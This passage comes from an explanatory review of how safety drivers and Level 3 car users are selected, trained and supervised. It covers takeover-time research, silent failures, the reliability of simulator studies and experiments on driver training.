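| The automated system | Studies the sensors, their weaknesses and the controls |
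| Closed course with the system | Meets staged hazards and deliberate faults that require a takeover, and practises noticing when attention has drifted |
| Public roads | Works under supervision, perhaps starting as a co-driver |

Of all the training, ordinary motorists are least likely to experience the deliberate faults. Instructors make the system fail, or run it in a degraded state, so that trainees learn to recognize problems before they encounter them in traffic. Instructors must never do this on a public road, and they can use a simulator for the more dangerous cases.

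Supervision continues after training. Before a trip, managers brief the crew on software changes and the system's known limits, and afterwards the crew reports what went wrong. Drivers may not use a personal phone, eat or wear headphones. The consortium recommends a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, and at least two people on board in early testing, so one can concentrate on safety while the other watches the equipment and takes notes. It also recommends a system that monitors the driver, preferably with immediate warnings. Drivers have periodic re-examinations and refresher courses, and some must retrain after a long absence.

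These rules reflect what developers agree on, and the evidence behind them is uneven. The consortium admits that no definitive research shows how long a test driver's shift should be, and refers to the limits for other transport workers, such as 11 hours' driving for American truck drivers carrying cargo. It relies on each company to train and examine its own drivers, although SAE International now also offers a certification exam.

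### Britain's code for trials

The Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023) addresses many of the same topics but gives fewer numbers. A company does not need a permit to test on British roads, but a court may consider a failure to follow the code when deciding liability. The safety driver must supervise the vehicle's systems as well as the road. On public roads they must hold the right category of licence, and the department strongly recommends several years' experience with that type of vehicle.

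The department particularly emphasises training in changes of control, and tells companies to monitor drivers' awareness just before each change. It lets companies decide how long shifts should be. Safety drivers must still obey the ban on looking at unrelated screens, and should look where a normal driver would, partly to avoid alarming other road users. As a backup, the vehicle should be able, as far as is reasonably possible, to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the safety driver does not respond.

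The government updated the code on 24 June 2026 to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements", according to the update history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). Plans for privately owned self-driving cars have developed separately. A consultation that closed in September 2026 covered draft safety principles for the vehicles, which must meet a higher standard than the average human driver, according to the government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026).

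### Whether bus drivers are the right people

Calvert and colleagues doubt that the best professional drivers would make the best supervisors, although professional drivers seem the obvious people to recruit. In their review, they ask who should be in charge of an automated bus in daily service. Supervising that bus may be harder than supervising a prototype in tests, because the shifts are likely to be longer, the work goes on for years and a finished system should fail less often.

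Someone who copes well with driving a bus through a city may not cope well with supervising an automated one, because driving is tiring when there is too much to do and supervising is tiring when there is too little. A simulator experiment by Saxby and colleagues compared these two kinds of fatigue by using gusts of wind to keep one group of drivers busy while another group only watched an automated car drive. Half an hour was enough to change how people felt, and it was the idle kind of fatigue that made them worse at braking or steering in an emergency.

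Professional drivers get sleepy too. The review cites a survey of 1,353 London bus drivers, who drove by hand, in which 21 per cent had to fight off sleepiness at least two or three times a week and 17 per cent had fallen asleep at the wheel in the previous year.

Calvert and colleagues look to the railways for a better way of choosing people. British train operators test applicants' ability to notice rare signals over a long period, divide their attention, remember rules and react quickly. The results are valid for five years unless a major life event changes the person's abilities. Train drivers also have regular medical examinations. According to one careers website, there are about 300 unsuccessful applicants for every job.

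For buses, the review suggests adding tests of whether applicants trust automation too much or too little, and of how easily they get bored. Simulator training would come next, then a period on real routes with an experienced colleague. The list is sensible, but the review found little research on people who supervise automated buses, so most of it comes from similar jobs. The railways are also an imperfect model, since tired train drivers still pass signals at danger.

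### Still human, and still on the payroll

Even carefully chosen and trained people have the limits of human monitors. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which attention during monitoring tasks declined within fifteen minutes, and sometimes within five. By that measure, two hours between breaks is a very long time. The consortium recognises that the job gets harder as the system improves.

One reply is that an employer can add other protections: a second person, a camera, a ban on phones and the power to take a tired driver off the road. The Google employees who fell asleep at the wheel had far less preparation than this. Real traffic is also more interesting than a laboratory display. The safety record of paid drivers should show whether these protections are enough.

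The other objection is cost. A bus company that replaces a driver with a supervisor still pays a wage, and if it follows the consortium's advice on breaks, about one minute in every nine it pays for is rest. A second crew member doubles the wage bill. A developer may accept these costs because it needs safety drivers only until its vehicles can operate without them. Britain already has a pilot scheme for vehicles without a safety driver, which the government guide *Interacting with self-driving vehicles* distinguishes from trials under the code.

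A bus company might also keep somebody on board for other reasons, such as helping passengers. But a person who is helping a passenger is not watching the road, so the bus must be able to handle emergencies on its own during that time. Professional drivers are hardly an option for private cars, since few people would buy an automated car and then hire someone to sit in it. Anyone who would trust only professionals with the job must therefore want private cars to provide their own fallback.

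## How long a takeover takes and how long an emergency allows

Whether a private car needs its own fallback depends partly on how far it travels while its driver gets ready. At 130 km/h, the highest speed that UN Regulation 157 allows for automated lane keeping, a car covers 36.1 metres every second. Suppose a stationary obstacle blocks the lane and the car does not respond. A driver who brakes steadily at a rate *a* from a speed *v* needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop, a distance the car would cover in *v*/2*a* seconds without braking. The latest moment to start braking is therefore the time budget minus *v*/2*a*.

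| Time budget | Distance covered at 130 km/h | Latest start for hard braking (8 m/s²) | Latest start for moderate braking (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 72 m | Already too late | Already too late |
| 5 s | 181 m | 2.7 s | 0.5 s |
| 10 s | 361 m | 7.7 s | 5.5 s |

With two seconds' warning, even a driver who braked instantly would hit the obstacle, so the only way to avoid it is to swerve. With five seconds, a driver who first brakes after four has taken over within the available time but still crashes. Ten seconds gives the driver time to look up, think and brake without alarming the driver behind.

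### Five seconds or seven

Many later studies took their definition of a driver's first real input from *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back* (2013), an early experiment by Gold, Damböck and colleagues. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. They told the participants that the system was flawless and gave them an absorbing visual task, half on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console. After about 15 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a crash in the lane, and the car issued a takeover request at the same moment. Half the participants had five seconds before they would reach the crash, and half had seven. Another 17 employees drove the same route by hand, with no warning sound.

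The drivers with five seconds responded sooner than those with seven. On average they first braked after 2.06 seconds rather than 3.10, and first steered after 2.27 seconds rather than 3.65. Most drivers in both groups braked although the next lane was empty, which Gold and colleagues interpreted as a way to gain time to decide. Three of those with five seconds made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Few people in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lane, so a takeover that seemed successful could have ended in a collision if a vehicle had been in the blind spot.

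People driving by hand drove much more smoothly. Their peak acceleration, combining braking and cornering, averaged 2.9 m/s² when they had five seconds and 1.8 m/s² when they had seven. For drivers taking over from automation, the averages were 6.8 and 5.7 m/s². Even with seven seconds, the tablet users drove more roughly than the manual drivers did with five, although they had slightly more time left when they began to act.

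Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers given less time to take over respond faster but generally worse. Their comparison with manual driving is more convincing than their comparison of five and seven seconds. They analysed only 15 and 13 drivers in the two automated groups, and chance could easily account for the difference in acceleration between them (p = 0.42). All the participants worked for a carmaker, and their average age was under 28.

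### Hands first, understanding later

A later study for German insurers tested a wider range of people and timed each step of the takeover. For *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath recruited 60 drivers aged 20 to 76 and tested them in a simulator without motion. One group drove manually and heard a warning where the others got a takeover request. A second group watched the road while the car drove itself, a third read newspaper articles on a tablet, and a fourth played Tetris, chosen because it is easy to learn and hard to put down. Each drive lasted about five minutes, at 120 km/h.

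| What the driver did | Time by which 90 per cent of the most distracted drivers had done it |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 s |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 s |
| Looked at a mirror and at the speedometer | 12–15 s |

So drivers commonly had control of the car for several seconds before they checked what was behind them or how fast they were going. Kuehn and colleagues treat those two glances as signs that a driver understands the situation. The glances are only rough signs, because people who are already driving don't check the speedometer at once either. The distracted drivers were up to five seconds later than the manual group, so the manual group took at least seven to ten seconds by the same measure.

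The results after the takeover were more encouraging. Some drivers had collisions or near misses, but about as often as people driving by hand. Drivers who had used the automation braked no later than those people for a hazard that appeared just after the request, and the most distracted ones then drove a little more slowly. It helped that the car stayed in its lane and kept its distance until the driver took over.

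Kuehn and colleagues recommended allowing more than eight seconds if at least 90 per cent of drivers are to react correctly. At 120 km/h, a car travels 267 metres in eight seconds. The person in the earlier example who was reading a phone at 90 km/h had exactly eight seconds. With that much time, about one in ten of the Tetris players might still not have switched the automation off when the car reached the crash scene. The simulated car stopped by itself if the driver had not taken over after ten seconds, and this happened with some drivers. Regulation 157 also normally requires a car to wait ten seconds before it begins its own stop. These results support that rule as long as the car can stop by itself, because ten seconds does not guarantee that every driver will take over in time.

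Observations on a real road point to a similar delay in attention. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2024) reports a Wizard-of-Oz study that filmed 30 Volvo employees on a ring road in Gothenburg. Each participant received four takeover requests after four to six minutes of apparently automated driving, and had six seconds to respond to each. At the moment of the request, 37 per cent of glances were on the road ahead, and this fell to 8 per cent one second later. Attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to its normal level in manual driving.

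The takeover request combined a sound with a written message and a shrinking red bar on the instrument panel, so drivers looked down from the road to read it. They also had to hold two buttons on the wheel for 0.6 seconds, with the progress shown on the same panel. A request projected onto the windscreen might distract drivers less, so the 15 seconds reflects this car's design as well as human limits.

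### What slows drivers down

A single experiment can test only a few of the things that might affect takeover time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. The 520 average takeover times from these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The researchers analysed the studies using three methods with different weaknesses. They first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as holding a device or having free hands. This isolates a cause, but they had only 4 to 17 studies for each comparison. They then correlated conditions with takeover times across all the studies, which uses much more data but can attribute one factor's effect to another. Finally, they fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of each factor while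 holding the others constant and accounts for similarities among results from the same experiment.

The model's typical case is an urgent Level 3 takeover after an audible request. The driver is doing a visual task with free hands and has no other traffic to consider. The estimated takeover time is 2.15 seconds, and various changes would lengthen it:

| Change | Extra time in direct comparisons | Extra time in the model |
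|---|---|---|
| A long budget or low urgency, instead of a short budget or high urgency | 1.35 s | 1.28 s |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s | 0.56 s |
| Other traffic to consider | 0.49 s | 0.43 s |
| A visual task with free hands, instead of none | 0.29 s | 0.20 s |

The methods agree well on everything except how large an effect a handheld device has. A driver holding a phone has to find somewhere to put it before taking the wheel, and Zhang and colleagues would ban handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible. A fixed screen avoids that movement, though the driver still has to look away from it.

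Drivers also responded 0.58 seconds sooner with a takeover request than without one. In a handful of studies, they responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal, presumably because people looking at something else can miss a light. Refinements such as placing the signal on the side where the danger is made almost no difference to response time.

Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age on takeover time. Six experiments compared younger and older groups directly, including one with average ages of 20 and 70, and the differences were inconsistent. Older participants seemed slower when the researchers correlated results across studies, but that may reflect the kinds of experiments they took part in. Older people have slower simple reactions but may compensate by taking over promptly even when there is no hurry, or by getting less absorbed in the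 non-driving task. Few of the volunteers were over 80, so the finding can't be extended to the oldest drivers.

The spread of takeover times between drivers also grew with the average (r = 0.82). If holding a phone raises a group's average from two to three seconds and the spread grows in proportion, the slowest drivers lose the most time. For example, a driver who would have taken four seconds takes six.

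### Could not, or did not need to

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. In one study that Zhang and colleagues cite, participants braked 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. In another, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they took over after 19.8 seconds on average. That average includes time they spent finishing what they were doing, so it overstates how long they needed.

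McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019) quantified this tendency in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*. Across studies with time budgets from 3 to 30 seconds, takeover time rose by about 0.27 seconds for each extra second of budget. At that rate, lengthening the budget from five seconds to ten would delay the driver's first input by about 1.4 seconds and leave about 3.6 more seconds for the manoeuvre. People driving by hand respond similarly, taking 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer for each extra second before a rear-end collision.

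A takeover time therefore depends on both how fast a driver can respond and how fast the driver chooses to respond. A driver with plenty of time may respond slowly out of care, checking the mirrors and settling into the seat first, while a fast response in an emergency may be panicked. McDonald and colleagues report that shorter time budgets led to harder braking and swerving, more wandering in the lane and more crashes.

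The speed and quality of a takeover may depend on different things. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, gave 57 drivers nine simulated takeovers each, with seven seconds for every one. Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings responded faster. The quality of their driving depended more on spare capacity, the gap between what drivers can handle and what the situation demands. An engineer who worked only on shortening takeover times could therefore fail to improve the quality of the driving.

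Researchers therefore disagree about how much time is enough. McDonald and colleagues found that experimenters most often allowed drivers seven seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found recommended times ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. The recommendations differ partly because of speed and traffic, and partly because the researchers had different aims. One team tested times of up to a minute and chose ten seconds as both safe and efficient. Another asked elderly drivers, who preferred 45 seconds to 15.

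On average, the recommended budgets left drivers about six seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so most of a good budget is for what happens after the driver first touches the wheel. Because both the takeover time and the time needed afterward vary, some researchers want the car to calculate a new budget for each takeover, as in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025).

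Liang and colleagues also suggest that takeovers get worse again when the time budget is too long, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. This is a hypothesis, and they have not yet measured how takeover quality varies with the budget's length. They expect an overly long budget to cause mostly inefficiency and annoyance while safety stays high, so a regulator worried about crashes has more reason to fear a budget that is too short.

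### Why averages mislead

Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, and the drivers who crash will mostly be the slow ones. An average takeover time of 2.7 seconds therefore does not show that a time budget of seven seconds is enough for all drivers.

The spread between drivers in Gold and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how many would fail to steer within a given time. Drivers given seven seconds to take over first steered after 3.65 seconds on average (standard deviation 1.33). Those given five seconds first steered after 2.27 seconds (standard deviation 0.66). The following shares assume that the times follow a lognormal curve, which is lopsided, with a long tail of slow responses. They illustrate the method and are not a forecast for real traffic.

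| Time budget | Not yet steering, based on the drivers who had 7 s | Not yet steering, based on the drivers who had 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 94% | 62% |
| 5 s | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10 s | 0.1% | Almost none |

At five seconds, the result in one column is about 80 times as high as in the other. The right-hand column is the fairer guide there, because those drivers faced a five-second emergency, while the left-hand column includes drivers who responded more slowly because they had more time. Comparing response times from a leisurely test with a short time budget makes drivers look worse than they are, and comparing times from an urgent test with a long budget makes them look better.

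Even the 0.2 per cent figure is too low, because a driver can start to steer and still crash. At 130 km/h with five seconds' warning, a driver with no free lane alongside has to brake hard within 2.7 seconds. If braking times follow the same kind of curve, with the mean of 2.06 seconds and standard deviation of 0.34 seconds that Gold and colleagues measured, about 3 per cent of drivers would brake too late.

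The ten-second row is the least reliable. The lognormal curve puts the share at one in 800, while an ordinary bell curve with the same mean and spread puts it at about one in a million, and 13 drivers are too few to show which is closer. The insurers' study suggests that both estimates are too low, because some drivers had not taken over after ten seconds even though only 60 people took part. Those drivers may have felt no urgency because their car could brake for itself, or they may have been too absorbed in the game.

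Published averages also look better than they should, because experimenters leave out drivers who never respond and so have no takeover time. Zhang and colleagues say that their results cannot show what time budget is safe. They give the example of a driver asleep at the wheel, whose response could be slower than 99.999 per cent of all responses.

### Two seconds, and no request

In the cases discussed so far, the car keeps driving after it issues a request, but in a severe failure it may stop driving at the same instant. Yao (2021), in *Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, compared such failures with planned exits from the system's operating conditions, in which the car kept driving for a while after the request. Drivers in the simulator responded faster to the sudden failure but steered worse, and their braking was no different.

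A silent failure is harder to handle because the driver first has to notice it. It can also leave very little time. On a motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car at 130 km/h that stopped steering and ran straight on would reach the lane marking, a metre or so from its side, in about 1.2 seconds. Zhang and colleagues' figure for a typical urgent takeover at Level 3 is 2.15 seconds, and that is for a driver who gets an audible request.

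Drivers who are supervising do better, but still not well. The same model gives an estimate of 1.62 seconds for Level 2, which would leave less than half a second if the driver had two seconds to respond. The insurers' supervising drivers took the wheel quickly, and about 90 per cent were holding it 2.5 seconds after the request. But after only five minutes of watching, they reacted more slowly than people driving by hand. By contrast, Gold and colleagues' manual drivers, who had five seconds and no warning, responded 1.23 seconds after the crash came into view, excluding one driver who had moved before it was visible.

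Few experiments have tested silent failures directly. McDonald and colleagues discuss two, both from 2014. In one, Strand and colleagues made the speed control fail without warning, either in a car with adaptive cruise control, where the driver was still steering, or in a Level 2 car, which also steered itself. After a complete failure, the Level 2 drivers more often reached the point where they could no longer have avoided a crash. This suggests that people are slower to notice that the car has stopped braking when they aren't steering either.

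The other experiment, by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, compared automation that handed over control at regular intervals with automation that switched off once the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In the second case, drivers needed 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to steady the car. McDonald and colleagues treat this case as a stand-in for silent failure. But Pipkorn and colleagues say a takeover request preceded both kinds of handover, so the experiment shows more about distracted drivers than about unannounced failures. *Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (2021) still described silent failures as a gap in the research and reported a simulator experiment to help fill it.

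The evidence is thin, but comparing takeover times with the time available strongly suggests that a driver who is reading cannot be the fallback for an unannounced event that allows two seconds or less. Even an attentive Level 2 driver will manage only some of those events.

### Simulators and real roads

Nearly all these times come from simulators, so they could be too long or too short. Participants feel safe and may respond less urgently than they would on a real motorway, but they are also fresh and half expecting a surprise. In most of the 129 studies they went through several takeovers, and people respond about a second faster in their second takeover than in their first.

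Comparisons between simulators and real cars are few and inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found that more realistic equipment made no significant difference to takeover times, but only five of the studies they analysed used a real car, and they grouped those with 40 that used moving simulators. Kuehn and colleagues note that simulator times correlate well with real ones. This correlation is useful for ranking designs, but it doesn't show that the times are equal, because one set could always be a second longer and still correlate perfectly with the other.

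Pipkorn and colleagues cite research in which drivers first looked back at the road within two seconds in simulators and within about three on a test track. Their own participants spent 41 per cent of the automated drive looking at the road, compared with 54 per cent in an earlier simulator study. Both comparisons suggest that simulators overstate how attentive drivers are. But the hidden driver may have contributed to the lower figure, because participants could see his head and shoulders and believed he was there to step in if the automation failed.

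Drivers in the manufacturers' road tests that Liang and colleagues cite took 1.14 seconds on average across 1,143 takeovers, less than half the average in the meta-analysis, but they were supervising the system.

A better answer would need every response time, not just averages, and a record of the drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues have asked researchers to publish data in that form. The answer would also need many takeovers. If nobody misses the budget in *n* independent takeovers, the true rate of misses could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 drivers would miss a ten-second budget therefore takes around 3,000 takeovers without a miss, but most experiments have only a few dozen participants.

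Carmakers with Level 3 cars on the road could collect data on real takeovers, because the car already has to detect whether its driver has responded. They would need to publish how long drivers took to respond, what they had been doing, how long the car had been driving itself and how often it stopped on its own. Silent failures, in which the car gives no warning, would still require experiments, preferably on a test track, with ordinary drivers who have ridden long enough to relax and have no reason to expect trouble. Each person could take part only once, because afterwards they would expect a failure.

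## What training changes

Training could make the most difference in emergencies that allow between two and ten seconds, when a second's delay may determine whether the car stops short of the obstacle. Most drivers who have ten seconds already take over in time, and a driver who is reading is unlikely to do so in two. Researchers have tried teaching people how the system works, teaching them a routine for looking around before they take the wheel, and having them practise taking over in a simulator. Several of these courses got people to look at the road sooner and more often. There is much less evidence that people then drove better, and none of the experiments has shown that they had fewer crashes.

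### Knowing what the car can't do

Owners' manuals try to prepare drivers by listing whatever might make the system fail, but people don't learn such lists well. Shaw and colleagues adapted a Tesla manual for one of their experiments, and its list included heavy rain, narrow or winding roads, mud, a misaligned bumper and a bicycle rack blocking a sensor.

Manser, Noble and colleagues (2019), in *Driver Training Research and Guidelines for Automated Vehicle Technology*, tested 40 people on a closed road in Virginia, half aged 18 to 25 and half 55 to 75. In a parked Tesla, one group read parts of the manual and the other worked through a multimedia lesson that had them try the controls. Only four of the 40 could then identify all the situations in which the adaptive cruise control might not work as expected, and only one could do so for lane keeping. After six laps of the track, the scores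 were no better, but people's average rating of their familiarity with automation had risen from about 3.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale.

The multimedia lesson taught people more about the car's sensors, but it made no difference to where they looked while driving. Whichever lesson they had, younger drivers doing another task looked away from the road for about 1.5 seconds at a time with the automation on, compared with 1.1 seconds when they were steering themselves.

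For the same project, 30 drivers aged 55 and over used a simulator in Texas. One group watched videos about a Level 2 system, another had a demonstration from an instructor, and a third got no training. Both kinds of training increased the time drivers spent looking at the road ahead, but neither improved how they followed the car in front when they drove manually between periods of automation. Each group had only five men and five women, so the experiment could have missed small or moderate effects.

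Manser and colleagues conclude that any training improves trust and performance compared with none, but their results don't support the claim about performance. The Virginia experiment had no untrained group, and the Texas experiment showed no driving advantage from training.

Two later experiments, reported in Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance*, had similar results. They varied what people learned about driver assistance and how they learned it. Participants' knowledge improved, and some kinds of training also led to faster responses or better steering, but only in some comparisons. The experiments found no evidence of better decisions. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity funded by American motoring clubs, published the work and says the link between training and safe driving on real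 roads needs more research.

Drivers may be willing to take training if it is offered. In *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025) had people drive a Ford Mustang Mach-E on a 107-mile route and offered them training without telling them to use it. Half could play short interactive lessons as they drove, and more than 80 per cent of them completed most or all of the course. The researchers chose a quiet route and started each lesson on a straight stretch of road, which would be hard to arrange for every owner. They did not test whether the lessons worked, but they cite research in which drivers who had brief formal instruction understood their system better than drivers who had spent six months learning by trial and error.

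### Limits or responsibility

Chelsea DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez, who study driver behaviour in Toronto, proposed teaching drivers their responsibilities instead of a list of the system's limitations. A driver who has forgotten that low sun can blind a camera may still remember to watch the road.

DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, compared the two approaches to teaching drivers about advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) in remote sessions. Afterwards, the two groups had about the same knowledge and intended to rely on the system to the same extent. Both approaches lowered trust in the system for situations it might not handle. The simpler approach therefore seemed to work as well, though intentions are weak evidence of what people do on the road.

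*Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024) tested participants in a simulated Level 2 car that reminded them to keep their eyes on the road. One group had learned the system's limits, another had learned about the driver's responsibility, and a third had no training. When there was no sign of trouble ahead, the responsibility group took fewer long glances (three seconds or more) at a non-driving task than either of the other groups.

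Takeover times gave weaker support for training. DeGuzman and Donmez found that people who had learned the limits took over later than both the responsibility group and people with no training. Perhaps they spent time working out whether the situation was one they had learned about. In a doctoral thesis, DeGuzman (2023) counts earlier takeovers among the benefits of responsibility training. That is fair as a comparison with teaching limits, but people given responsibility training may have taken over no earlier than those with no training.

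Level 2 drivers should be taught to watch the road, but Level 3 users also need to learn how to resume driving.

### Check, assess, take over

Pilots memorise checklists so that they can recall them quickly in an emergency, and Shaw and colleagues wanted something similar for Level 3 users. They called their routine CHAT, for "check, assess, takeover". Drivers first check that they are ready, then look for hazards in all the mirrors and the blind spot. Next they assess the car's position, the road, the situation and what they will have to do. They take the controls only after these steps. The researchers hoped the routine would become as automatic as the "mirror, signal, manoeuvre" that British learners are taught.

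Participants learned the routine from a 15-minute slide presentation with recorded commentary. The presentation also covered the levels of automation and the driver's responsibilities, and included an exercise in spotting the dangers in a bird's-eye view of a takeover. A comparison group spent 15 minutes with the adapted Tesla manual. After a short practice drive, everyone rode along a simulated dual carriageway for about ten minutes, using phones, laptops or books they had brought. The car then gave them 60 seconds to prepare, followed by a ten-second countdown, before it handed over control. As the warning began, another car came up behind and tailgated them.

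| | Learned CHAT (11 people) | Read the manual (13 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average mirror checks while the car drove itself | 37.8 | 15.8 |
| Average mirror checks between the warning and manual driving | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Average time from the warning to the first look at the road or a mirror | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Average further time before they finally left the non-driving task | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |
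| Noticed the tailgating car | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |

These differences are large for such a short lesson, and noticing a tailgater helps a driver who is about to change lanes. The group that read the manual also trusted the automation more after one uneventful drive, while the CHAT group's trust stayed the same.

But once people were driving by hand, there was no clear difference between the two groups in how steadily they kept their lane, how often they corrected the steering or how close they came to other vehicles. Shaw and colleagues point out that they had taught no handling skills and that the handover was easy. They also interpret the CHAT group's slower lane changes as caution. These began 4.3 seconds after the last confirming mirror check, compared with 2.2 seconds in the other group. The longer delay is not obviously safer, although the CHAT group did keep checking as they moved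 across.

It isn't clear which part of the lesson worked. The CHAT group learned a routine but also heard why a Level 3 user should stay aware of the traffic. That explanation alone might have led them to look in the mirrors.

The experiment provides little evidence about emergencies. Even the trained drivers took 7.3 seconds on average to look up, though they had no reason to hurry. That would leave less than a second in the earlier example of a crash scene eight seconds ahead. The order of the steps is a bigger worry because it leaves braking until last, as the driving assessors' all-round look does.

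### Practising the takeover

Two simulator experiments gave people repeated practice in taking over. Yao taught drivers to calm down, check carefully around the car, and then take over safely and smoothly. Of 45 participants, a third practised once a day for three days, a third did all three sessions on one day, and a third had no training. All took the same test before training, straight after it and a week later. They played Tetris until the car prompted them to take over because of roadworks, a broken-down car or a vehicle cutting in.

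The training did not make drivers respond faster to a request, and Yao suggests that this response is close to instinctive and so hard to train. Both trained groups turned the wheel less sharply than the untrained group, which Yao credits to the training. But that comparison pools all three tests, including the one taken before any training, and there was no sign that the trained groups improved more than the untrained group between tests (p = 0.47). The trained drivers may have been gentler from the start. Both trained and untrained drivers kept to their lane better in the second test. Spreading the practice over three days had no clear advantage over doing it all at once.

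Wang and colleagues got clearer results with a longer course. They recruited 48 new drivers with an average age of 22. All had held a licence for less than a year, had driven under 5,000 kilometres and had never used driver assistance. The drivers had a general introduction and one practice takeover before the researchers split them into three groups of 16.

The first group learned only how to operate the system. The second group also had lessons meant to change their knowledge and attitudes. They discussed recent crashes involving automation, studied what a Level 3 car cannot do, learned how a demanding task slows the return to driving, and went over a driver's legal liability under Chinese rules. One case study, a 1987 airliner crash in Michigan, illustrated the danger of interrupted tasks.

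The third group had all of that and also practised. Their instructor broke the takeover into steps: leave the task and scan the road; switch off the automation with the pedal, wheel or button; then keep watching the traffic and choose a manoeuvre. They rehearsed four times and learned after each attempt how quickly and accurately they had responded.

In the test, each person took control four times, with six or ten seconds' notice of roadworks or dense fog. Two takeovers interrupted mental arithmetic that they could pause at any time, and the other two interrupted a memory task that ran at its own pace, in which they had to pick out the number shown before the current one.

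| | Knowledge and attitude, compared with basic instruction | Knowledge, attitude and practice, compared with basic instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road after the request | 0.65 s sooner | 0.76 s sooner |
| Switching off the automation | 0.85 s sooner | 0.82 s sooner |
| Share of time looking at the task before the request | 14.6 percentage points less | 22.8 percentage points less |
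| Average distance from the middle of the lane | No clear difference | 0.11 m less |
| Workload people reported, on a 20-point scale | No clear difference | 2.4 points lower |
| Trust in the automation | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Talking about crashes and responsibility got people back to driving about 0.8 seconds sooner, and adding rehearsal did not make them any faster.

Practice made taking over feel easier, and people who had practised spent more time looking at the mirrors and roadsides before the takeover request. They also scanned a wider area than the other two groups, but only during the arithmetic task, which they could put aside. The size of this effect is uncertain because the three published differences between the groups are inconsistent with one another.

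The evidence that practice improves steering is weaker than Wang and colleagues' conclusions suggest. They write that the people who had practised kept closer to the middle of the lane than both other groups, but their results show a clear difference only from the group with basic instruction. Maximum braking did not differ between any of the groups.

Wang and colleagues argue that practice worked by building skill, since behaviour changed while trust stayed the same. Skill may explain the changes in workload and scanning, but it can't explain the faster reactions, because people reacted faster even without practice.

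A simpler explanation is that trained drivers were less absorbed when the request to take over came. They had spent more of the drive watching the road, and those who had practised also completed less of the arithmetic. The researchers had told everyone that their job was to supervise the car, and the lessons emphasised what happens to drivers who don't. The CHAT group behaved similarly, making more than twice as many mirror checks as the group that read the manual while the car was driving. In both experiments, training seems to have made Level 3 users behave somewhat more like Level 2 drivers. This is probably safer, but owners who bought a Level 3 car so that they could read may not keep it up for long.

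Practice may help drivers more if they trust the car too much. In *Fully automated driving* (2016), William Payre and colleagues reported that rehearsing the return to manual control reduced the harm done by excessive trust. They recommended teaching drivers how the system works so that they respond better in an emergency, and suggested that buyers could do a similar practice session when they first get the car.

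### Later, and in a different emergency

Wang and colleagues tested people straight after the lesson, and Shaw and colleagues saw each participant for about an hour in total, but a driver might be trained on the day they buy the car and not need the training until two years later. Yao's participants still drove as well a week afterwards, but so did the people who had never had the training, so the lasting benefit probably came from the experience of the test itself. Results after one week are also weak evidence of how people would drive after two years.

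Skills may not transfer to situations that the course left out. DeGuzman and Donmez tested some events that their training had covered and some that it had not. Responsibility training had extra benefits in the events it had covered, such as people spending more time looking at the clues that something was about to happen. Yao used the same three test scenes each time, so participants could remember them, and Yao accepts that this may have hidden any effect of the training. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, every takeover came on a straight road, with a spoken request that gave the reason and the number of seconds left, which is easier than a real emergency is likely to be.

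Shaw and colleagues give an example from aviation of how much the content of a course matters. Boeing 737 Max pilots reportedly received brief, self-guided computer training that left out a new automated system. When that system malfunctioned, one crew coped by drawing on their general knowledge and experience, but two later malfunctions ended in fatal crashes. If trained airline pilots can be unprepared for a failure that their course left out, so can a driver who has had 15 minutes of slides.

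Evidence from ordinary driving is somewhat more encouraging and shows that a lesson can change where people look in a real car. Wang and colleagues cite a field study of a programme that teaches new drivers not to look away from the road for too long. People who had taken it looked at something inside the car for 2.5 seconds or more in 42 per cent of the test situations, against 60 per cent of those who had taken a dummy course. They were driving manually, though, with no automation to make them less attentive.

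These experiments also don't show that training helps with silent failures. Wang and colleagues expect wider scanning to help people notice them, but their test included none. The help would probably be limited, judging by the CHAT experiment, where trained drivers checked a mirror about once every 16 seconds during automated driving. They also looked at the road ahead, which that figure doesn't count, but most hazards that allow only two seconds would still begin and end between checks.

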